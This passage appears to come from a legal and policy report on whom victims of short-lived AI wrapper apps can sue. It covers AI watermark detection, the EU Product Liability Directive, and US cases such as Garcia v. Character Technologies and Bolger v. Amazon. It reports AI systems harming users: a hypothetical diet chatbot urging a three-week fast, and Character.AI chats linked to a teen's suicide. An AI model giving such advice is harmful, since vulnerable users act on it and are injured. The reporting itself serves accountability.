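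Images provide the best evidence of which model an app uses. OpenAI puts both a label and a watermark in images made through its API, except those from a few models it is about to retire. Anyone can upload an image to its checking page. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, written for developers, gives a sample result that lists OpenAI as the issuer, "gpt-image" as the model and 18:34:12 on 27 July 2026 as the time of creation. A time that exact might help OpenAI find the request that produced the image, if it still had its records.

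Taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove the label. The watermark may survive, but checking it may not show which model made the picture or when. OpenAI's image watermark is SynthID, a Google technology that Nvidia has also adopted, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026), so SynthID alone doesn't prove that a picture came from Google.

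Text watermarks work by slightly changing how the model chooses among likely words. A detector with the secret key checks whether the choices follow the pattern more often than chance would explain. Coverage varies by provider:

- OpenAI marks API text only if the deployer switches the feature on, so a dishonest deployer can simply leave it off.
- Anthropic supports marking in Claude models launched since 2 August, including when apps reach them through the API or another company's cloud, according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic adds invisible watermarks to Claude-generated text*.
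- Google marks text from the Gemini API, according to a corrected reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on its developer forum. An earlier reply had said the opposite.

Watermark detection is far from certain. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found OpenAI's basic watermark in 69.0% of Spanish texts and 42.2% of Romanian ones. The EU code doesn't require a watermark in answers under about 150 words, so a diet app's two-sentence reply about fasting might carry none. Rewriting can remove a watermark, and proofreading with Claude can add one to text a person wrote (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). A harmed user can't easily check a text herself, because OpenAI and Anthropic limit access to their text detectors.

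A missing mark is weak evidence about which model made an image. The operator of a nudify site that runs a downloaded model can leave watermarks out, and editing may have removed the marks from a genuine OpenAI image.

Even a perfect mark identifies only the provider or model, not the deployer. OpenAI's marks contain no details of the user, organisation or prompt, and the company warns against inferring an account from them. A provider could add a coded account number that only it could read, and disclose the account holder only under a court order. The provider could then trace a saved picture to a deployer long after the logs had gone, unless the deployer had bought access through a reseller that didn't name its customers. But it could also trace every picture its customers publish, including satire by people with good reason to stay anonymous. Limiting the code to new, unverified accounts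 would reduce that risk and still cover the deployers who are hardest to find.

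## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

A woman who has found out which company's model powered her diet app still needs a legal basis for making that company pay. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, may give her one. It makes manufacturers compensate people hurt by defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly covers software.

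The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Which rules apply depends on when a product first became available in the EU, so short-lived apps will come under the new rules sooner than most products. An app launched in the summer of 2026 stays under the old rules, but if its operator closes it and launches another in January 2027, the new app is covered.

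An update that amounts to a "substantial modification" can also bring an old app under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no other test, the term means an unforeseen change that affects the product's performance, purpose or type and increases or alters the danger. Replacing the model behind an app might qualify.

### Definitions and kinds of damage

| Term | Meaning in the Directive |
|---|---|
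| Product | Any movable item, including software, electricity and raw materials |
| Component | Any item, physical or not, or any related service that is built into a product or connected with it |
| Related service | A digital service without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions |
| Manufacturer | Anyone who develops or produces a product, has one designed or made, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it |
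| Defective | Lacking the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires |

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Compensation covers the resulting financial losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages. National law decides whether it also covers pain and suffering. The new rules cover the first €500 of property damage, which the old rules excluded.

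### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Twelve other countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

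Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that week that the law had passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the law would cover apps from the 9th. Austria was running late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Other countries may also have finished transposing the directive during the autumn.

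A country's delay in writing the directive into national law matters to victims because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the country acts, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

### Applying the rules to a vanished diet app

Suppose the diet app from the earlier example launches on 20 January 2027, its user lives in Germany, and its operator, who gave a false name, is somewhere outside the EU. As before, the app gives the fasting advice on 10 March and closes on 25 March, and the user complains to the model provider on 5 May.

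The app is a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive's recitals, explanatory notes that guide courts without binding them, treat software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. The operator is the app's manufacturer, even if he is one person who built it in a weekend. He would still be the manufacturer if he had paid a freelancer to write the code, because someone who has a product designed also counts.

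The model probably counts as a component of the app. The app can't answer users without it, so access through an API fits the definition of a related service. The recitals give similar examples, such as live traffic data for a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other products. No court has ruled on model APIs yet.

A related service counts only if it is within the manufacturer's control, meaning that the app maker controls the connection to it. The app maker doesn't need to understand or control how the model works. The diet app's operator meets this test because it chose the model and wrote the code that calls it. An app that lets users enter their own API key for any model they like is less clear, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it possible. The models on Kumma's menu would probably count, since FoloToy offered them as part of the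 toy.

The operator is therefore liable for defects in the model as well as in his own code. The model provider is also liable if its model was defective and made the app defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the operator's instructions. The provider would have a good defence if the hidden instructions told the model to approve any fast a user proposed. But it has to prove this, and it would normally have deleted its copy of those instructions within two months, so routine deletion can weaken the provider's defence as well as the user's claim.

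In most countries the provider could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that Finland's draft left this defence out, while Germany and eight other countries were keeping it. The defence should seldom succeed for dangerous health advice, because AI companies know that their models sometimes give bad answers, even if they may not know how to prevent every one.

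A court deciding whether the app was defective considers how the operator presented it, how people could be expected to use it and who its intended users were. Advice to fast for three weeks falls well short of what people can expect from a diet coach. A notice that "answers may be wrong" would not be enough, since under the recitals a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes the predictable behaviour of children, which would matter for a talking toy.

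A court may also consider a recall or another safety measure by a company in the supply chain. A model provider's decision to suspend an app might therefore become evidence that the app was defective, though it would not create a presumption of defectiveness. A later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so in a case like Kumma's, a family would need more than PIRG's finding that the bear had improved.

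### Who is liable when the operator is missing

If the manufacturer is outside the EU or nobody can identify it, other companies may have to pay. The table shows how each condition applies to the diet app, first if it is sold only on the operator's website and then if it is sold through an app store.

| Who may be liable | Condition | Own website | App store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product was defective and caused damage | Cannot be found | Cannot be found |
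| Component manufacturer | Its component made the product defective | The model provider | The model provider |
| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and the importer placed the product on the EU market | Probably nobody | The store, if a court decides that it played this role |
| Authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU and appointed it in writing | Nobody | Nobody |
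| Fulfilment service | The manufacturer is outside the EU, there is no importer or representative in the EU, and the company does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching | Nobody | Nobody |
| Distributor | No liable company in the EU can be identified, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplying distributor, within a month of the victim's request | Nobody | The store, if it acted as a distributor |
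| Online platform | As for a distributor, and an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or a trader under its control | Nobody | Depends on how the store presented the app |

When the Directive entered into force, an announcement carried by EUbusiness said that there is now "always an economic operator within the EU" from whom a victim can claim. This is roughly true of physical goods, because somebody has to import, store or deliver them. If an imported talking bear injures someone after the toymaker has closed, the victim might still be able to claim from the company that ran the fulfilment warehouse. An app sold on its own website needs no such company, so the woman may be able to claim only from the model provider, or from nobody if the operator used a downloaded model.

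With an app store, the outcome depends on whether an ordinary buyer would believe the store was the seller. She could argue that it looked like the seller because it reviewed the app and took her payment. The store would answer that the developer's name was on the listing. If she won that argument, the store could not avoid liability by giving her an address in Hong Kong, because the company it names must be established in the EU. It might be able to name a European subsidiary of the model provider, if it knew whose model the app used.

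The Directive lets member states compensate victims who can't get payment from anyone, including when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, as with many closed apps. States may use an existing compensation scheme or create one, preferably without public money. They don't have to do either, and neither Reed Smith nor Freeman and colleagues mention a country that plans such a scheme for software.

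### What marketplaces must know about traders

The Digital Services Act gives a victim a better chance of finding the operator. Before a trader can sell to EU consumers through an online marketplace, the marketplace must collect the trader's name, address, telephone number, email address, payment account details, any company registration number, and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. It must make its best efforts to check that the details are reliable, and suspend traders who don't correct false ones. App stores count as marketplaces, but marketplaces run by the smallest companies are exempt.

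Shoppers can see the trader's contact details but not the identity document or bank account details, which the marketplace may disclose only where the law requires it. The identity document and bank account details matter most if the public address turns out to be a parcel shop, as it did for the nudify app Florie. The marketplace must delete all of this information six months after its contract with the trader ends. An operator who sells only on his own website never has to give a marketplace this information.

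### Disclosure and presumptions

The woman must prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a dated screenshot and her hospital records, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, disclosure can include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose, such as a readable summary of its logs. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft expressly allowed courts to order this, while Finland's was more cautious.

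These rules bind only the parties to the case. The European Union left disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the woman sues only the operator, the Directive doesn't help her get records from the model provider. If she has a plausible case against the provider as the maker of a defective component, she has good reason to sue it too, because she can then request its records directly.

Courts must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them. They presume a defect in three situations:

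- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the woman needs to show only that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI model works, or even how it made her case harder to prove. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive", which might help claimants but might also conflict with the Directive.

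The presumption for undisclosed evidence will often be of limited use. It would probably apply to an operator who ignored the court, but a judgment against an unidentified person with no assets is worth little. A provider that deleted its log on schedule, before hearing of the woman, would have no log to disclose. She would then have to rely on her screenshot and the presumption for difficult cases.

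### Joint liability and recourse

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. If a court puts the woman's losses at €20,000 and finds the model defective, she can collect all of it from the model provider, even if the court considers the operator mainly to blame. The provider may then try to recover money from the operator, using national law and the indemnity in its API contract. If the operator cannot pay, the provider bears the loss.

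The liability caps in API contracts don't affect her, because no contract can limit what a company owes an injured person under the Directive. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce her compensation either, though her own negligence may. The provider might argue that she was negligent to fast for three weeks on a chatbot's advice.

An honest deployer could fare worse. If the same app belonged to a small German company that stayed open, the woman could collect the €20,000 from that company even if the model caused the defect. The company could seek recourse from the provider, but if their contract capped the provider's liability at a year's fees, and national law upheld the cap, it would recover at most $600. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls businesses in this position the "squeezed middle", caught between their model supplier's terms and their own customers'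 demands.

Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds software with Claude Code and was about to test his first app with outside users, argues that the new liability matters more to small software makers than the AI Act does. He is probably right about businesses like his, which plan to stay open under their own names. The Directive offers some relief to small software makers, but only to those who supply components, who can agree with the company that builds their software into a larger product that it won't seek recourse from them. This rule doesn't help a deployer that buys a model from OpenAI.

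Making the provider pay in full seems fair if its model was defective, because it can spread the cost across its customers and it chose to sell to an operator it couldn't identify. The case for making the provider pay is much weaker if the app's design caused the harm, and the defence for component makers reflects that. It is difficult to prove whether the model or the app's design was at fault once the records are gone.

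### Three years to sue, thirty days of logs

A victim has three years to start a case from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company she could hold liable. The three years don't begin for a company she couldn't reasonably have identified. She also faces a final limit of ten years from the product's launch, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The dates below assume that she got the app through a store and that the app's contract with the store ended when the app closed.

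| Record or right | Ends |
|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic log | 9 April 2027 |
| Ordinary Google log | 4 May 2027 |
| App store's identity records on the operator | 25 September 2027 |
| Her claim against the model provider, if she learned everything on 5 May 2027 | May 2030 |
| Final limit, for an injury that appeared promptly | January 2037 |

The ten-year limit suits a defective boiler, which an expert can inspect years later, but an app leaves nothing to inspect once its server is gone. A log kept for 30 days is deleted long before the limit expires, so the woman should ask the provider to save its records well before she decides whether to sue.

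### Bad advice, lost money and hobby apps

The woman's claim could fail because the app harmed her only through words. Information isn't a product under the recitals, so the Directive excludes the content of e-books and media files. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

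A model provider would cite that case. The woman could answer that a newspaper only carries an author's words, while her app computed a reply to her question. The recitals describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and keep manufacturers liable when they design products that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. Her argument is better, at least for an app sold as a personal coach, because producing suitable advice is what the software is for. If courts treated every answer as mere information, the Directive would cover very few of the ways a chatbot can hurt somebody. But the text doesn't settle whether such answers are mere information, and this is the biggest uncertainty for wrapper apps until the Court of Justice decides.

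The Directive clearly does not cover purely financial losses. The men who bought coins on the fake dating apps lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so they would need another claim, such as fraud. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents sold to businesses and consumers. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its agent.

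Privacy violations and discrimination don't qualify by themselves either. The victim doesn't have to be the product's user, so a girl whose classmate used an app to make a fake nude of her could claim if she suffered medically recognised psychological harm. She would still have to prove that the app was defective, even though it did what its maker intended. The EU's ban on nudification apps should help her prove this, because a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires.

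The Directive covers free apps if they are part of a business. A free app that makes money from advertising would normally qualify. A student who shares a free diet bot with friends, earns nothing from it and doesn't use their data is probably not acting commercially, so the Directive wouldn't apply to him. The company that sold him access to the model might still be liable, because its API is a commercial product.

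Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is also exempt. If an operator builds an exempt model into a paid app, the operator, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. Many nudify sites run on downloadable models, so their victims may be unable to find the operator or sue the model's developer.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's rules apply before anyone is hurt, and some of them create records a victim could use. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) traces these duties along the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model must document the model's design, testing and limitations, and must give companies that build on it enough information to meet their own obligations. Users have no right to these documents, but a court could order a defendant to disclose them, and they might show that a provider had known its model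 gave dangerous health advice.

Under the AI Act, the makers of high-risk AI systems ("providers") must design them to keep logs automatically. The organisations that use those systems ("deployers") must store the logs for at least six months. If a start-up builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, the start-up is the provider and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

Six months is much longer than the usual 30 days, but few of the apps that have caused trouble would qualify as high-risk. The high-risk category includes AI used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. It probably does not include an ordinary diet coach or companion chatbot, although a diet app that claimed to treat an illness might count as a medical device.

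The logging duties have also been delayed. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay affects liability cases because the recitals to the Product Liability Directive let a court presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. Until the duties apply, a victim usually can't rely on missing logs to invoke that presumption.

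### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The proposal dealt with claims that somebody had been at fault. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk systems, even before a victim had sued. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

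Supporters of the withdrawal argued that businesses already had to adapt to the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, and that a third set of rules would add costs before anyone knew whether the first two had left a gap. Opponents, including consumer groups and Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, answered that the gap was already visible because the Product Liability Directive excludes financial loss and discrimination. Without common rules, victims of those harms depend on 27 different national laws.

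The opponents are right about the gap, but the proposal would have done little for victims of short-lived apps. A man cheated by a fake dating app can already prove that the messages persuaded him to pay, and a presumption about causation wouldn't help him identify whom to sue. The power to preserve evidence early would have been more useful, but it covered only high-risk systems, which almost certainly excluded the dating apps. It would help him more if any injured person could ask a court to order that one app's logs be preserved.

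## United States law on component makers and absent sellers

The operator of a wrapper app may have too little money to be worth suing, even if the victim finds him. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this also makes accidents more likely, because someone who can lose only what he owns has little reason to prevent harm that costs far more. American victims in this position have tried to sue the company that supplied a part of the product or the marketplace that sold it, but courts disagree about when either has to pay.

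### A deployer with $5,000

Suppose a deployer has $5,000 in assets, and his diet app has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. A week of testing would take $2,000 worth of his time and cut that chance to 0.1%.

| | No testing | A week of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to users | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm plus the cost of testing | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| What the deployer expects to pay in damages | $50 | $5 |
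| His damages plus the cost of testing | $50 | $2,005 |

Testing would save $7,000 overall, but it would leave the deployer $1,955 worse off, so he skips it. He also has too strong an incentive to launch the app. If he expects to earn $3,000 from it, he comes out $2,950 ahead while exposing other people to $10,000 of expected harm.

A deployer's incentive to test depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, he pays for harm even if he was careful, so testing is worthwhile to him only if he owns more than about $222,000. Under negligence, a careful deployer pays nothing, and the threshold falls to $200,000. Shavell found the problem of limited assets less severe under negligence for this reason, but neither rule gives someone with $5,000 much reason to test.

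If the deployer has only a one-in-ten chance of being traced, his expected payment without testing falls from $50 to $5. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from one who can't pay. The two problems need different remedies. An identity check makes a deployer easier to find, but it doesn't increase his assets, so his victim would still be $995,000 short.

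Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal penalties. He also considered extending liability to a party that has its own money and can control what the injurer does. For a wrapper app, the obvious candidate is the model provider.

### When the maker of a part is liable

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. In Florida, a component maker can be liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable when the component was sound, if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the combination was defective.

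A company that sells a pump to a hot-tub manufacturer is liable if the pump's wiring gives a bather an electric shock. It normally isn't liable if the pump works properly but the manufacturer leaves the drain uncovered, unless the pump company's engineers helped design the drain. This limit is sensible for a general-purpose part, since a pump maker can't inspect every product that contains its pumps.

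### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked on conversational models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including one against Google as a component maker. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway decided only that the allegations would be enough if Garcia proved them, not that Google had done anything wrong.

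Google argued that it had supplied no part of the app. Judge Conway agreed that the app's use of technology similar to a model Google had made public would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its design. She pointed to Google's cloud service, which provided the specialised chips the app needed to run, as evidence of substantial participation. She alleged that the model was defective because its humanlike manner led her son to take its words too seriously.

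Judge Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires that the defendant actually knew of the wrong and substantially helped commit it. Carelessly failing to notice the wrong or providing a routine service is not enough. Garcia cited internal Google research on the dangers of its conversational models and alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

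In the same ruling, Judge Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. She was also "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The component ruling, which Garcia's lawyer called "historic", doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial judge. The case later settled (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app was defective.

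### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI built its own model and later adapted downloadable ones to save money, so it was never a typical wrapper app. Its finances still show that even a well-known company can become unable to pay. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023, and Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal with it in 2024. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

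CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. This was only the opening bid. If the company raised nothing more and had no other money, its creditors would receive less than 40 cents on the dollar, before bankruptcy costs. Anyone with an unpaid injury claim would probably have to compete with those creditors for the money. The early court filings reviewed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) did not explain how the bankruptcy would treat lawsuits.

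Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but not those against a solvent co-defendant. A family with a new claim would therefore have a strong reason to sue Google, as Garcia did.

Character.AI's records are also for sale. On 4 November, a court approved the bidding rules and scheduled an auction for 1 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the assets on offer included models, training data and users' private conversations. He wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had been entitled to collect the data. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had raised the same question.

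An injured user would want the buyer to preserve her conversations as evidence, but millions of other users would probably not want theirs sold. A sale order could address both concerns by requiring the seller to set aside the records of people with claims and delete or restrict the rest. The company planned to wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared, according to its *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The records would then need a custodian, as a smaller app's records do when it closes.

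### Could a model provider be liable in the same way?

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a "complex" history between Google and Character.AI, in which Google developed the technology, spun it out, licensed it back, rehired key engineers and provided cloud services. The operator of a diet app usually has no connection to OpenAI beyond an account billed monthly.

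In one respect, a victim of the diet app would have a stronger case than Garcia, because the provider undoubtedly supplies the model that generates every answer. If the model recommends a three-week fast without being told to encourage fasting, she can argue that the component itself is defective. Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas would still be an obstacle, as the rule on mere information may be in Europe. She would therefore do better to argue that the model lacked a safeguard against dangerous medical requests than that one of its sentences was wrong.

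If the app's design was at fault, she would need to show that the provider substantially participated in designing it. That would be difficult, because the provider sells the same API to everyone. Judge Conway cited an earlier case in which a company designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn, and even that did not count as substantial participation.

An aiding and abetting claim against the API provider would also be weak. A provider that has never heard of the app has no actual knowledge of the harm, and an API that anyone with a credit card can use looks like a routine service. A complaint that named the app might give the provider that knowledge, but the service would still look routine. California's AB 621 removes this difficulty only for claims against companies that supply deepfake pornography sites.

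These rules can discourage a provider from getting involved in the apps built on its model. A provider whose engineers helped improve a companion app's design would be more exposed to a lawsuit than one that issued a key and never looked at the product. A court could reduce this problem by treating safety advice differently from help with building the app. As of early December 2026, no published American ruling appears to have applied the component-parts rule to an ordinary API provider.

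### Amazon and the sellers who vanished

American courts have more experience with missing sellers on Amazon, where outside companies sell goods under their own names. Heather Oberdorf lost the sight in one eye when a dog collar bought there broke and the leash sprang back at her. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller, The Furry Gang. In 2019 a federal appeals panel held that Amazon could be liable under Pennsylvania law. The full court set that decision aside to reconsider it, and the parties settled before Pennsylvania's highest court could rule on the question.

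In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and badly burned its buyer, Angela Bolger. The listing named the seller as "E-Life", a name used by a Hong Kong company that never appeared in court. Amazon had stored the battery, taken Bolger's payment and shipped the battery in Amazon packaging. The court reasoned that Amazon was a direct link between the seller and the buyer, might be the only company she could reach, and could press its sellers to make safer products. In 2021, another California appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Loomis v. Amazon* to a hoverboard shipped by the seller rather than Amazon.

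Texas reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control that her family bought from a seller in China. As in Bolger's case, Amazon had stored and shipped the product. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a "seller" under the state's product liability statute because it had never held legal title to the remote. Texas law can make a seller liable when the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, but that rule didn't help the McMillans because Amazon didn't count as a seller.

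The California approach serves victims better, and it makes sense to apply it to Amazon, which controlled almost everything between the listing and the delivery. The Texas approach is more predictable, since a company knows whether it owns a product. But it lets a company run most of a sale and avoid a seller's liability by never taking title.

### Is a model provider like a marketplace?

| | Amazon in Bolger's case | Provider of a diet app's model |
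|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the buyer | Took her order and payment | Usually none |
| Control over the product | Stored and delivered it unchanged | Writes the answers, but the deployer sets the instructions and can edit the result |
| Knowledge of the seller | Account and bank details | Account and payment details, or only a gateway's |
| Earnings | A share of the sale | A fee for each request, even if the app earns nothing |
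| Ways to apply pressure | Remove the listing or withhold the seller's money | Cut off the API key |

The model provider has more control than Amazon over what causes the harm, but much less over the sale. It doesn't choose the app's name, advertising or price, and it may never see the finished product. It also doesn't hold the operator's earnings, whereas Amazon can withhold a seller's earnings while it investigates a complaint. The provider is more like a company that made the cells inside Bolger's battery. That company should pay if the cells were faulty, but it has no obvious responsibility for a badly designed casing.

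Apple's and Google's app stores resemble Amazon more closely than OpenAI does, because they handle the sale. A Californian hurt by a paid app could therefore rely on *Bolger* more easily against the store than against OpenAI, but she would still have to persuade a court that the app was a product. In Texas, the store could respond that it never owned the app.

In August 2021 Amazon also volunteered to pay valid claims of under $1,000 for injury or property damage from defective products, whoever had sold them. It said it might pay larger claims if a seller didn't respond. Though too little for a hospital stay, $1,000 would have repaid everything that many users of the fake dating apps had spent. However, the scheme didn't cover lost money.

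### The INFORM Consumers Act

Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces in the United States to verify their high-volume sellers. A seller counts as high-volume after making at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue on the marketplace within a year. It must then supply a bank account, a tax number, contact details and proof of identity within ten days, and the marketplace has ten more days to verify them. Sellers with at least $20,000 in annual revenue on the marketplace must generally disclose their name and address to buyers. The marketplace must suspend sellers who don't comply. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the law. It doesn't make the marketplace pay for a seller's defective product.

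The Act covers only physical goods, so it would apply to a talking toy bear sold on Amazon but not to a diet app. Even if Congress extended it to software, it would work too slowly for the shortest-lived apps. At $10 a subscription, an app would reach the threshold with its 500th sale. If that took a week, the verification deadline could fall on the 27th day, by which time the operator might have closed the app. The EU's rule that a marketplace must check a trader before the first sale is better suited to such apps.

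A version of this rule for model providers could require them to check a deployer's identity once its API spending passed a set level. That would spare students and hobbyists, but it would miss an app that used little of the API and harmed only a few people. The threshold could be lower for apps that gave health advice or served children, if the provider knew what the app did.

### The AI LEAD Act

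The *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability law for AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it is meant to encourage safe AI by "holding companies accountable for their choices" without prescribing particular safety steps. As of June 2026, BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still listed the bill's last action as referral to the committee. Senator Blackburn's office has published a broader AI bill with a section that follows the same outline.

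The bill divides responsibility between developers, which design, code, produce, own or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, which use or operate it. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it.

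Someone who builds a diet app on OpenAI's model could fall into both groups. He operates the model, but he also codes and owns the app, and the bill defines "AI system" broadly enough to include an application built on a model. He would then be liable for defects in the app's design even if he hadn't misused the model.

The provider's liability would depend largely on the uses it intended. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it alters the system's purpose, function or design. A provider could point to a ban on medical advice in its usage policy and argue that the diet app was to blame. The victim could answer that the provider had reasonably anticipated such apps, since so many exist. If the test ignored what the developer reasonably anticipated, a provider could reduce its liability by banning more uses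 and never enforcing the bans.

Under the bill, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would help a patient whose hospital used diagnostic software from a company that had failed. With wrapper apps, however, the deployer is usually the one that disappears, and the bill does not make the model's developer liable for the missing deployer's mistakes. A victim could still sue the model's developer over a defect in the model itself, even if she had no contract with that developer.

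Under the bill, a court would have to dismiss a deployer from a case if the developer was present and able to pay and the deployer wasn't otherwise liable. This would protect a small company better than the EU's rules, which might make it pay in full for a supplier's defect. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. For example, a $600 cap on liability to a customer whose app had seriously injured someone would be hard to defend.

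**Foreign developers.** Before offering an AI system in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint a permanent US resident as its agent to receive legal papers. The Attorney General would publish a register of these agents. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that a developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the country, and that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce this.

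An agent would save a victim months of trying to deliver a lawsuit abroad, but the agent wouldn't have to pay the judgment. The people behind a romance scam would not register. The rule would work better if app stores and model providers had to check the register before serving a foreign developer, which the bill doesn't require.

The bill reaches further than the EU directive because its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury and severe emotional distress. It could cover a man who paid a fake girlfriend or a girl whose classmates shared a fake nude of her. Victims would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

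### Compulsory insurance

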